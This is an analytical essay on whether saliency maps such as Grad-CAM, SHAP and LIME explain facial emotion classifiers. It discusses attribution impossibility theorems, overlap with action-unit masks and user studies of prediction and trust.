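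In *Deep-Emotion*, the maps of three frightened faces all include the mouth, and one also includes part of the forehead. The paper suggests that this face had strong forehead lines, which the other two lacked. That may be right, but the map would look the same if the network had responded to a shadow on the forehead.

Many maps also don't show whether the evidence counted for or against the label. *Deep Representation of Facial Geometric and Photometric Attributes* (2015), which classifies expressions from 3D scans, uses the absolute value of the gradient, which removes the sign, and Grad-CAM drops the negative evidence. Even if a map shows both signs and marks the brows as evidence against "happy", the viewer still doesn't know whether raising or lowering them would increase the score for "happy".

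Movement is even harder to show. Action units are movements, but Johnson and colleagues found that some researchers gave their models only single frames from video datasets. Such a model cannot tell an opening mouth from a closing one, or lowered brows from brows that always sit low, and a map of the frame cannot supply the missing information. Other models do process sequences, but the maps for every frame might simply mark the mouth in red. They would not show whether the model used the speed at which the mouth opened, the order in which the mouth opened and the brows rose, or just the mouth's shape at its widest point.

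### Why this label and not another

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the network found its evidence but give no reason to prefer one label to the other. Rudin also criticises the habit of showing only the map for the correct label. Readers then can't tell whether the maps for all the labels are identical, and the map they see could look just as convincing if the model were always wrong.

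The example uses attention maps, which often do not depend on the label. Grad-CAM maps do, and they can separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph because the animals are in different places, but different expressions involve the same parts of the face. In the list of action units that Gaya-Morey and colleagues used, surprise consists of AU1, AU2, AU5 and AU26, the jaw drop. Fear consists of the same four plus AU4, AU7 and AU20, which lower the brows, tighten the eyelids and stretch the lips. A classifier that followed this list would have to choose "surprise" over "fear" because those last three movements were missing. Accurate maps for the two labels could therefore both mark the brows, eyes and mouth, one because the movements were absent and the other because they were present.

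Something like this may have happened in the networks that Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained. For two of them, VGG16 and VGG19, the average heatmaps were much alike across all six expressions. Yet both networks were right at least 80% of the time, so they must have used something to tell the expressions apart that the average heatmaps barely show. Averaging may have hidden some differences that were visible in the maps of single faces. The 2015 study of 3D scans likewise found that the mouth was the most salient part for all the expressions. It took this as a sign that the network used discriminative parts of the face, but the mouth's salience for every expression does not explain how the network chose between them.

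In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2022) write that people often want to know why a puzzling output occurred instead of the one they expected. Users want to know what about the input would have to be different, for example that the lips would have to stretch sideways. Zhang and Lim therefore consider it naive to answer by subtracting the map for "fear" from the map for "surprise", since this only shows how the attributions differ.

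### The impossibility theorem

These gaps make it risky to use a map to predict what the model would do with a slightly different face. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some popular methods, such predictions may be no better than guesses.

A user might want to know whether opening the mouth slightly wider would raise or lower the score for "surprised". By the theorem, a model whose score would rise and one whose score would fall can give the mouth exactly the same attribution. From the attribution alone, she cannot be sure of predicting the direction better than by guessing at random.

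Suppose a model has one input, the openness of the mouth, from 0 (closed) to 1. It gives a score of 0.7 to a face with an openness of 0.8, and 0.2 to a face with a closed mouth. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these scores, so the mouth's attribution is 0.5. One such model's score might rise steadily across the whole range. Another's might peak at an openness of 0.6 and already be falling at 0.8, perhaps because very wide mouths in its training data were yawns. The attribution is 0.5 for both, although opening the mouth further would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

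#### Assumptions and formal statement

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, now with an average over a baseline distribution $\mu$ in place of a single baseline picture:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for model $f$ and input $x$. Linearity means if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM are not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover them.

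There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline usually does.
- The class of possible models, $\mathcal{F}$, is rich enough. For each behaviour the user wants to test, it must include models that behave that way near $x_j$ and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

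The two surprise classifiers only illustrate the problem, since their features have just two values and the theorem requires a continuous range.

Now let $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ be two ways in which the output might depend on feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, such as rising and falling. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ be the sets of models that behave in these ways while the other features stay fixed. The user has some rule $h$ that takes the attributions and returns the probability of answering $g^{(1)}$. Its worst-case success rates on the two sets are:

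$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{(0)}}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every rule $h$,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. A rule that always answers "rising" achieves 1 and 0.

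The proof generalises the example of the open mouth. The attribution depends partly on the model's outputs at the baseline, which may be far from the face. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both, because one can change a model's outputs far from the face until the attribution reaches that value, while leaving its behaviour near the face the same.

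#### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a network trained on faces may never behave like the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways, first with the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for a certain range of baselines, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

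They also ran experiments on eight datasets, five with tables and three with small images, and trained ten networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. The accuracy of SHAP and integrated gradients was close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images the accuracy of all the methods was close to guessing.

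The experiments used no images of faces and treated each pixel as a separate feature. People viewing a saliency map of a face ask about whole regions, and those questions may be easier to answer. Still, the experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

The theorem still allows attributions to be useful in some cases. A user who knows that the model is linear can work out its behaviour from the attributions. A plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. A user may also know something else about the model that rules out the cases where attributions fail.

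Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. With $n$ runs at random values, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects such an effect with a probability of at least

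$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give about 92%. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that getting above 90% for ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, would take roughly 20,000 runs. Direct testing is therefore practical for a narrow question, such as whether covering the mouth changes the label, but finding out everything a network responds to would take many more runs.

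#### Faithful but uninformative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work to plain gradients and other explanations. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could do on other inputs more than the output alone does. An explanation that only repeats the output is therefore uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful.

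Gradients are provably uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable, because the slope may change right next to the input. SHAP is uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is a decision tree, which could have any depth. This holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. Both methods become informative if the recipient knows a suitable limit on the model's complexity, such as that its slopes change slowly or that the tree is shallow.

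The proofs cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave the implications for images to future work. If the result carries over to faces, a heatmap would need to come with information about how abruptly the network's behaviour can change. Günther and colleagues still see some use for uninformative explanations, which can suggest ideas to a developer looking for errors, but they are concerned about high-stakes uses, where people rely on the conclusions they draw.

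### What the person feels

Even if someone solved all these problems and produced a map with the complete rule attached, the map would explain only the label, not what the person feels. If a delighted smile and a polite one produced the same pixels, they would get the same label and the same map.

The training data rarely show whether people felt the emotions they expressed. Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained their networks mostly on posed expressions, including 213 pictures of ten Japanese actresses. Zhang and Lim trained a voice classifier on recordings of 24 actors who read fixed sentences in eight emotional styles. An accurate map might show which part of a sentence led the classifier to label an actor's reading as angry, but not whether a caller who sounds similar is angry.

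Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared their heatmaps with masks they drew of the facial regions that the action units involve. The overlap averaged 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Even a perfect match would not answer Barrett and colleagues' objection that the expression is weak evidence of the emotion. Johnson and colleagues add that expressions vary with gender, culture and circumstances such as stress. If a driver lowers her brows against the sun and her car's monitor classes her as angry, an accurate map will mark her brows, which may make the wrong label look better supported.

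## Why a map that looks right is taken for understanding

The driver in that example would probably find the map convincing, because people look at the brows to judge whether someone is angry. Saliency maps of faces often persuade people this way. The map marks the eyes and mouth, which people use to recognise expressions, so the classifier seems to work much as a person does. Researchers reason like this too. *Towards Trustworthy AI* argues that its models became easier to interpret because the SHAP maps agreed with the action units, although it adds that such maps need an expert to interpret them.

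Both observations can be true and the conclusion still false. The map supports the conclusion only if a network that worked differently would have been less likely to produce it. Let $H$ be the claim that the network judges expressions as people do, and $E$ the fact that its map marks the eyes and mouth. By Bayes' rule, the odds of $H$ after seeing the map are:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

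Suppose 95% of human-like networks and 85% of other networks would produce such a map. Someone who gave $H$ a 50% chance should then raise that estimate to about 53%.

These figures are invented, but the 85% is probably not far too high, because many of the differences between cropped faces are around the eyes and mouth. These include glasses, make-up, moustaches and signs of age, so a network that had learned to associate lipstick with happiness would also produce a map that highlights the mouth.

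### Twelve networks and the action units

Gaya-Morey and colleagues measured how well such maps match the human description of an expression. They trained their twelve networks only on expression labels, then checked whether the networks used the parts of the face where the action units appear. They trained each network five times, holding back a different fifth of the people each time. Eleven networks correctly labelled 80% to 84% of the held-back pictures, and ResNet50 correctly labelled 74%. In an earlier experiment, 109 people correctly labelled about 73% of a sample from the same collections.

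For each expression, the researchers took a list of action units, found the facial landmarks that each one moves, and marked the areas around them. They called the result an Ekman mask. They then divided each of the 72 averaged LIME heatmaps into an important and an unimportant part, using an algorithm that chooses the threshold between high and low values automatically. If $A$ is the important part of the heatmap and $M$ is the mask, the two main measures of agreement are intersection over union (IoU) and the F1 score:

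$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A\cap M|}{|A|+|M|}$$

If the heatmap and the mask each cover 100 squares and share 40 of them, the IoU is 40/160, or 0.25, and the F1 score is 80/200, or 0.40. The actual averages were close, at 0.2476 for IoU and 0.3806 for F1.

| Expression | Action units in the mask | Mean IoU | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
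| Disgust | 9, 15 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Fear | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 20, 26 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Before measuring the overlap, Gaya-Morey and colleagues inspected the heatmaps by eye and found that the important regions "make sense in general" compared with human perception. They described the heatmaps for happiness as human-like because these concentrated on the lower part of the face, but happiness had the second-lowest measured overlap of the six expressions.

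Overlap also failed to identify the more accurate networks. InceptionV3 had the highest average IoU, 0.31, but ResNet50 came second with 0.28, although it was the least accurate of the twelve. AlexNet had the lowest, 0.21, and was more accurate than ResNet50. The other eleven networks were about equally accurate, so these results are weak evidence of a general trend, but they do show that a network can look comparatively human-like and still make more mistakes than the others.

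The mouth mattered for every expression, and it stood out in almost all of the 48 heatmaps from the eight deeper networks. Gaya-Morey and colleagues consider this a departure from Ekman's descriptions, but it may not be, because every expression on their own list of action units includes a movement of the lips or jaw: AU23 for anger, AU15 for disgust and sadness, AU20 and AU26 for fear, AU12 for happiness and AU26 for surprise. A network that followed the list exactly would also use the mouth for every expression.

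### Networks, LIME or masks?

Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to focus on different parts of the face than people do. That could explain the low overlap, but so could LIME or the masks.

The networks seem to account for some of it. LIME's settings and the masks were the same for all twelve, so they cannot by themselves explain why some networks scored higher than others. For anger, the networks with the highest overlap used both the forehead and the mouth, while those with the lowest did not use the forehead. A network also does not need to use every movement in a mask. If the lips are enough to separate happiness from the other five labels, it can identify happiness correctly without using AU6, which raises the cheeks.

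Even if a network used exactly the right regions, LIME could lower the overlap, because the borders of its segments may not match those of the masks. If the networks mistook LIME's black patches for open mouths, the mouth could also seem important for every expression. Another problem is that the automatic threshold divides every heatmap into two parts, even when the relevance is spread over most of the face, as it was for anger.

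The masks are the least certain part of the comparison because they come from a theory about which muscles move. Gaya-Morey and colleagues treat them as the human standard, but nobody measured which parts of these faces people used. People may well recognise a smile from the mouth alone.

An IoU of 0.25 is also hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. If the heatmap and the mask each covered 40% of the picture and fell independently, they would share 16% of it and together cover 64%, which gives an IoU of 0.25. If each covered 20%, the same calculation gives 0.11. Gaya-Morey and colleagues do not report scores for random regions or untrained networks. Such scores would matter most for disgust, where the networks with the highest overlap concentrated on the centre of the face, because a fixed blob over the nose might have scored well too.

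### Comparing maps with human clicks

Researchers can avoid relying on a theory by recording which parts of a face people need. Park and Wallraven (2021), in *Comparing Facial Expression Recognition in Humans and Machines*, blurred 280 web photographs from AffectNet until nobody could recognise the expressions. Students at Korea University clicked on a photograph to reveal small circles of it, using as few clicks as they could, and then chose between two labels, such as "fear" and "surprise". The 22 students in the analysis were right 83.9% of the time. They mostly clicked on the left eye first, then the right eye, and then the mouth. On difficult faces they often went back to the left eye.

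The researchers also trained 28 networks, one for each pair of the eight labels, and made saliency maps for them with three methods: CAM, Grad-CAM (which developed from CAM), and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the mask of a given size that most affects the output. They measured the overlap between the maps and the clicks with the Dice coefficient, which has the same formula as the F1 score.

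Extremal Perturbation agreed with the clicks significantly better than the other two methods. CAM and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly, as expected, because their calculations are nearly the same on this type of network. Every comparison used the same networks and clicks, so the difference came entirely from how the maps were made. A researcher who had used only Extremal Perturbation would have judged the networks more human-like than one who had used only Grad-CAM.

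Park and Wallraven also compared the networks' mistakes with the students'. When the 28 networks voted on all eight labels, they were right about half the time, and their pattern of answers correlated with the students' at up to .93. Correct answers were the most common kind for both groups, which by itself would produce a high correlation, so this is not strong evidence of similarity. The accuracy figures are not comparable either, because the students chose between two labels and the networks chose among eight.

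Human clicks are not a universal standard. All the participants were East Asian, and Park and Wallraven cite research in which East Asians concentrated on the eyes while Western participants also used the mouth. A map that marks only the eyes might therefore count as more human-like by East Asian standards than by Western ones.

### Scoring maps against expert knowledge

A group at the University of Bamberg has developed a different score. It builds on the boxes that Rieger and colleagues had drawn around facial regions. Finzel, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition*, replaced the boxes with polygons that follow the facial landmarks more closely. They applied them to two networks that detect action units, and used LRP to make the maps. The score is the share of the positive relevance that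 falls inside the expected region:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}$$

A score of 1 means all the positive relevance is inside the polygon, and anything above 0.5 means most of it is. The researchers scored only pictures in which the network had correctly detected the action unit. Even so, no polygon's average score came close to 0.5. For one network, a VGG-16, the averages ranged from 0.008 for AU17, the chin raiser, to 0.239 for AU10, the upper lip raiser.

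A high share of relevance in the right place did not mean good detection. On the test pictures, AU10 had the highest share, but the VGG-16 detected it poorly, with an F1 score of 0.19. The network detected AU25, which parts the lips, much better, with an F1 score of 0.69, although only 3.6% of the relevance was inside the polygon. Finzel and colleagues suggest that the network had learned where to find AU10 but met many unfamiliar pictures in the test, and that it may not have treated the expected region as important for AU25. Both explanations are possible, but the scores do not test them.

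Whether a map is judged right also depends heavily on how the expert draws the region. For AU4, the brow lowerer, the second network had 57.9% of its relevance inside the box on CK+, but only 11.8% inside the polygon. Someone using the box would have concluded that the network relied mainly on the correct part of the face.

Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not account for the size of the region. If relevance were spread evenly across the picture, a polygon covering 2% of it would score 0.02, so a score of 0.12 would be six times the even-spread value. A box covering 40% of the picture would need a score of 2.4 to do as well, which is impossible. A low score for a narrow polygon can therefore be better evidence than a high score for a large box.

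### Training a map to look right

A developer who is unhappy with such scores could train the network to produce better-looking maps. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, show how to do this for photographs of objects and scenes. They add the map to the training objective:

$$L = L_y + \omega_M L_M$$

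Here $L_y$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $L_M$ is the average squared difference between the network's Grad-CAM map and a reference map, and $\omega_M$ sets how much that difference counts. The reference map was one that another network produced for a sharp version of the same photograph. For an emotion classifier, a developer could use a mask of the expected action unit regions instead.

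After such training, a large overlap with the mask shows that the training worked. It is no longer independent evidence that the network recognises expressions as people do, because the developer trained the network to produce that overlap. A viewer who sees the mouth marked in red and concludes that the network discovered the mouth's importance by itself is mistaken for the same reason.

The training may still have improved the network. Grad-CAM maps depend on the network's activity, so pushing the heat towards the mouth could make the network use the mouth more. But training might instead find weights that move the heat while leaving most answers unchanged. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim warn that someone could retrain an unfair model's explanations to make it appear fair. A developer would need a test outside the training objective, such as covering the mouth, to find out whether the network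 really changed.

Park and Wallraven instead tried to guide their networks through the input, by training them further on pictures that showed only the parts people had clicked on. The combined accuracy fell from about 50% to 44%, and the networks began to predict "neutral" far too often. The test was small, with only ten original photographs for each pair of labels, but it does not support the idea that showing a network what people look at makes it recognise expressions the way people do.

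Gaya-Morey and colleagues mostly avoided circularity by training only on expression labels. Some circularity may remain because one of their five collections was CK+, whose labels had to satisfy rules about action units.

### What the viewer adds

A saliency map marks only a place in the image, so the viewer has to supply the reason. If the face is smiling, most viewers would probably assume that the network responded to the smile. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues argue in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions about what is plausible, and can do so even when the explanation is completely faithful.

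In a 2022 study, fifty online workers each read 150 short sentences with highlighted words, where a darker colour meant that a word had more influence on a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. For each sentence, they rated how important one word had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so the ratings should have depended only on the colour.

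Schuff and colleagues found that colour had by far the strongest effect on people's ratings. But people also rated strongly positive or negative words higher, which suggests that they were partly reporting what they would have considered important themselves. One participant gave a full stop only 3 out of 7 "even though the AI coded it as red color". Longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they had a larger coloured area. People judged a colour partly by comparing it with the others in the sentence, and the title of a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), reports a similar influence.

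Word length mattered again in a German version of the study and in one that used real integrated gradients. The effect of positive and negative words was not significant with the real attributions, so the evidence for that bias is weaker, though German participants also mixed their own opinions into their comments. Showing the scores as bar charts removed the effect of word length. None of these studies used faces. If people read maps of faces in the same way, they may discount heat on the hairline, as the participant discounted the full stop, and accept heat on the mouth without question.

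#### Maps that cover too much

The way software draws a map also affects whether people think it fits the object. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023), Zhao, Li and Berger showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps of photographs with one outlined object. Each person saw the maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks with only two values. For each of 60 photographs, they saw nine versions of the same map with different display settings and selected every version they thought captured the object well.

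People were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spread well beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. When the map spread too far, they accepted 3.9 of the heatmaps and 4.2 of the contour drawings, but only 2.6 of the masks.

Zhao and colleagues asked only about the fit between the map and the object, not about what the model had done. Still, a viewer who believes that a map fits has taken the first step towards concluding that the model understands. Grad-CAM's large, smooth blobs make it easy to judge the fit leniently. If a blob covers the lips, the chin and half of each cheek, many people would probably still say that it marks the mouth.

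#### Doubting a correct answer

People can also reject a correct answer because its map looks wrong. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim found that Grad-CAM maps of blurred photographs often moved away from the object. In one example, the map for "fish" marked the man holding it. In their main experiment on this, 155 people saw photographs with the system's label and a map, and judged which of ten labels was right. When the photographs were moderately blurred, people chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with the displaced map and 9.5% of the time with a map from a network trained to correct the displacement. They were also less confident in the right label with the displaced map (75.4% compared with 82.8%).

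The displaced maps may have been faithful, since Zhang and colleagues write that they truly reflected the ordinary network's reasoning. The researchers call a corrected map faithful when it resembles the map for the sharp photograph, which is not the usual sense of the word. People had more trust in the maps that pointed to the object.

Pointing to the object can be useful. Some participants recognised a blurred church only after the map drew their attention to the steeple. But this helped them understand the photograph, and a person who knew nothing about the network could have helped them just as well by marking the steeple.

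When the pictures were strongly blurred, the corrected maps no longer led to better decisions, yet people still rated them as more truthful and more helpful than the displaced maps. The helpfulness ratings were 0.60 and −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. Two participants judged a map by what they thought was in the picture. One said an accurate map highlighted the wrong thing, and took this back after seeing the sharp photograph of a dog. The other found a misleading map helpful until the sharp picture showed that the heat was in the wrong place.

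#### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to believe they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it, and then they rate their understanding lower. One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. This mistake seems especially easy to make with a saliency map of a face, since everyone can name the mouth and the eyes.

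In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations produce this illusion. They used a table of loan applications, with a model that predicted whether each applicant would fail to repay. SHAP values determined the colour of each cell, red for a higher risk and blue for a lower one. In the online version, 107 people rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at five points:

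| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

The explanations made people feel that they understood the model better, but they did only somewhat better than guessing on the test. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before getting any explanation. Of the 107 participants, 77 ended with a lower rating than they had given right after exploring the explanations. In a second version, a researcher supervised 40 people by video, and their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write down how the model worked.

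The explanations may not have caused all of the overconfidence. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 without them, and everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so Chromik and colleagues could not measure how much the explanations contributed. Bad test results would also lower most people's opinion of their understanding. Still, most participants noticed how little they knew only after seeing their mistakes, and someone who sees a heatmap next to an emotion label usually gets no such test.

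### Agreement as a first check

Comparing maps with what experts know about faces can still be useful. Finzel and colleagues offer their method as a debugging tool for developers and as an aid for experts in facial expression. A developer can use a low score to decide which action units to investigate, even if the score does not show what went wrong. Researchers have also used averaged heatmaps to look for age bias.

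The check is more informative when a map fails it than when a map passes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the map puts most of its heat on the background for 2% of sound networks and 20% of faulty ones. Someone who gave a network a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to about 9% after seeing such a map. A drop that large can justify an investigation, whereas an expected map justifies little confidence. The fault may still lie with the explanation method, as it might have when LIME marked part of the neck in Weitz and colleagues' pictures of pain.

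Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that if a network used the same features as people, its decisions would be easier to understand and its errors easier to identify and correct. That is a good reason to build such a network, but a map with a red mouth does not show that anyone has built one. They also mention that in some studies, accuracy increased trust in expression classifiers more than explanations did, so a developer who wants justified trust might do better to publish error rates.

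A developer can easily make the check stricter. She could write down the expected regions before seeing any maps, so that she cannot invent a reason for whatever they highlight. She could then use the same method to score maps from an untrained network and a fixed blob over the mouth. If the trained network scores no better than the blob, its agreement with the experts is very weak evidence of understanding.

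## Whether people can predict an emotion classifier from its saliency maps

A map can match an expert's idea of an expression and still not help the person looking at it. To find out whether maps help, Nahulanthran and colleagues ran a forward simulation test with 280 people. They recruited the participants online in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States and divided them into seven groups of 40.

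Each person first studied 14 posed faces from CK+. For each of seven labels, the model had classified one face correctly and one incorrectly. Everyone saw the correct label next to the model's prediction, and the control group saw nothing more. Three groups also saw a mask made with LIME, SHAP or plain gradients. Another three also saw action units. One of these groups saw them as a short list in words, such as "Nose Wrinkled", one as outlines drawn on the face, and one in both forms.

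The test used stills from Aff-Wild2. People continued to see the explanations but no longer saw the correct labels or the model's answers. For each face, they named the emotion they saw and then predicted the model's output. The model had misclassified half of the 28 faces, so someone who recognised every expression and always expected the model to agree would have predicted only 14 outputs correctly.

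### Masks and words

People who saw LIME, SHAP or gradient masks, or drawn action units, did not predict the model's output significantly better than the control group (F(4, 195) = 2.21, p = .07, above the usual .05 threshold). People who saw action units described in words did better than the control group, whether the words appeared alone (p = .0002) or with drawings (p < .0001). The group with words and drawings also did better than the group with drawings alone (p = .0001). The groups were about equally good at naming the emotions, so these differences did not come from some people being better at reading faces.

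| What people saw with the face | Better than controls at predicting the model | More appropriate trust than controls |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP or gradient mask | Not detected | Not detected |
| Drawn action units | Not detected | Yes |
| Action units in words | Yes | Yes |
| Action units in words and drawn | Yes | Yes |

Nahulanthran and colleagues conclude that purely visual explanations are not enough for people to understand an expression classifier. That is a stronger claim than a p-value of .07 can support. The F value compares the differences between group averages with the differences between people in the same group, and it can be converted into the share of all the variation in scores that the groups account for:

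$$\eta^2 = \frac{df_1 F}{df_1 F + df_2} = \frac{4 \times 2.21}{4 \times 2.21 + 195} \approx 0.043$$

Differences between the five groups in this comparison accounted for about 4% of the variation. Chance would have produced about 2% on average if the explanations had made no difference. The same formula gives 23% for the comparison of words, drawings and no explanation.

The visual formats may therefore have had no effect or a modest one. The researchers had chosen the group sizes to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (0.25 on the scale they used), and the observed effect was about 0.21. A direct comparison of two groups of 40 would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. If SHAP masks had helped a little, or LIME masks had confused people a little, the study could easily have missed it. To show that masks don't help, researchers would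 have to decide beforehand what benefit is too small to matter, and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

The study also did not compare the words directly with the LIME, SHAP or gradient masks, because the researchers analysed the visual formats separately from the three kinds of action unit explanation. People given words did better than the control group and people given masks did not, but that does not by itself prove that words work better than masks. The gap between them is wide enough that a direct test would probably have confirmed the difference. The paper's claim that words and drawings together work better than either alone has less support, since the reported tests show an advantage only over drawings.

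Some features of the experiment may have put the masks at a disadvantage. Each mask either fully showed or fully hid a region, and the experiment did not include Grad-CAM, the most common method in studies of this kind. People also learned from posed studio faces but were tested on video stills, where the model may make mistakes for different reasons. This would make it harder to apply anything they had learned from the masks. People need less learning to use a list of action units, because most can read "nose wrinkled" and think of disgust.

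### Whether the words gave away the answer

The action units came from a second network that Nahulanthran and colleagues attached to the classifier. It took 4,032 values from inside the classifier, along with the classifier's eight emotion scores, and classified each of 15 action units as present or absent. On CK+, it was at least 96% accurate.

With this arrangement, the classifier's answer can leak into the explanation. Suppose the classifier labels a sad face "happy" because of a bright patch on the cheek. The second network then receives a high score for "happy". It learned from CK+, where every face labelled "happy" has AU12 (lip corner puller), so it may report AU12 because of that score, whatever the mouth is doing. A participant who reads this thinks of a smile and correctly predicts that the classifier will answer "happy", but she doesn't learn that the bright patch caused that answer.

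In the extreme case, the explanation could be the word "happy". Everyone would then predict the output perfectly without learning anything more about how the classifier works. Masks can also give away the label, because software makes each one for a particular label, but a mask of the mouth fits almost any expression, while a list of three action units may fit only one or two. Some of the advantage of words over masks could come from this difference alone.

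The results do not show how much leaked, because the second network also had access to what the classifier had extracted from the face and may have detected real movements. Researchers could retrain the second network without the eight emotion scores and repeat the study. They could also hide the explanations during the test, so that people had to rely on what they had learned from the first 14 faces. Neither change would show that the classifier uses action units. To test that, researchers would have to edit one movement in a picture, such as the raised lip corners, and see whether the classifier's answer changed.

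### Knowing when to doubt the model

Nahulanthran and colleagues scored appropriate trust separately, using the same two answers. If $g$ is the emotion a person sees in a face and $m$ is the one she expects from the model, her score over the 28 faces is:

$$T = \frac{1}{28}\left(\sum_{\text{model right}} [g = m] + \sum_{\text{model wrong}} [g \neq m]\right)$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Blanket trust and blanket distrust therefore both score 0.5.

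On this measure, drawn action units did better than LIME, SHAP, gradient masks and no explanation (p < .001). The group a participant was in accounted for about 19% of the variation, compared with 4% for predictions. All three kinds of action unit explanation did better than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

The drawings may have improved trust without clearly improving prediction because the trust score is less demanding. Suppose a person sees a sad face and expects the model to answer "angry", but it answers "fear". She has correctly expected a mistake, so she gets credit for appropriate trust even though her prediction is wrong. Conversely, if she and the model both mistake a sad face for a frightened one, she may predict its answer correctly, but her trust is scored as misplaced.

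The drawings may have helped because of the same leak. If the outlines suggest a smile on a face that looks sad to a participant, she has good reason to expect the model's answer to differ from hers. That helps in this experiment because that answer is hidden. Most real products show the answer, and a user who sees "happy" next to a sad face can notice the conflict without any explanation. The experiment could not test whether action units give users information that the label does not, so it cannot show whether they would improve trust in a real product.

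In questionnaires after the test, people rated their trust in the model, and everyone except the control group also rated how satisfactory the explanations were. Neither rating differed significantly between groups. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would have seen no reason to prefer action units to masks, even though people who saw action units were better at predicting the model's mistakes.

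### Controlling a classifier with one's own face

The same group had reported large benefits in a smaller study the year before. In *I think you need help! Here's why*, 20 people steered a dot across a grid with obstacles and moving enemies while a laptop camera filmed their faces. Software detected their facial action units, and fixed rules converted these into an emotion. If most of the emotions detected within two seconds were negative or were surprise, the game offered a hint about where the enemies would move next.

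Ten players were told only that the game would detect emotions on video and use them to trigger hints. The other ten watched a five-minute video explaining which emotions triggered hints and which action units mattered for each emotion. They could also open a window during the game to see the action units behind an output. On average, these players triggered 2.76 hints per game, compared with 0.66 for the others, and ran into enemies 0.32 times per game, compared with 0.99. Afterwards, everyone had one minute to move a dot using only facial expressions. The players given explanations scored 53.8 on average and the others 26.7 (p = .015).

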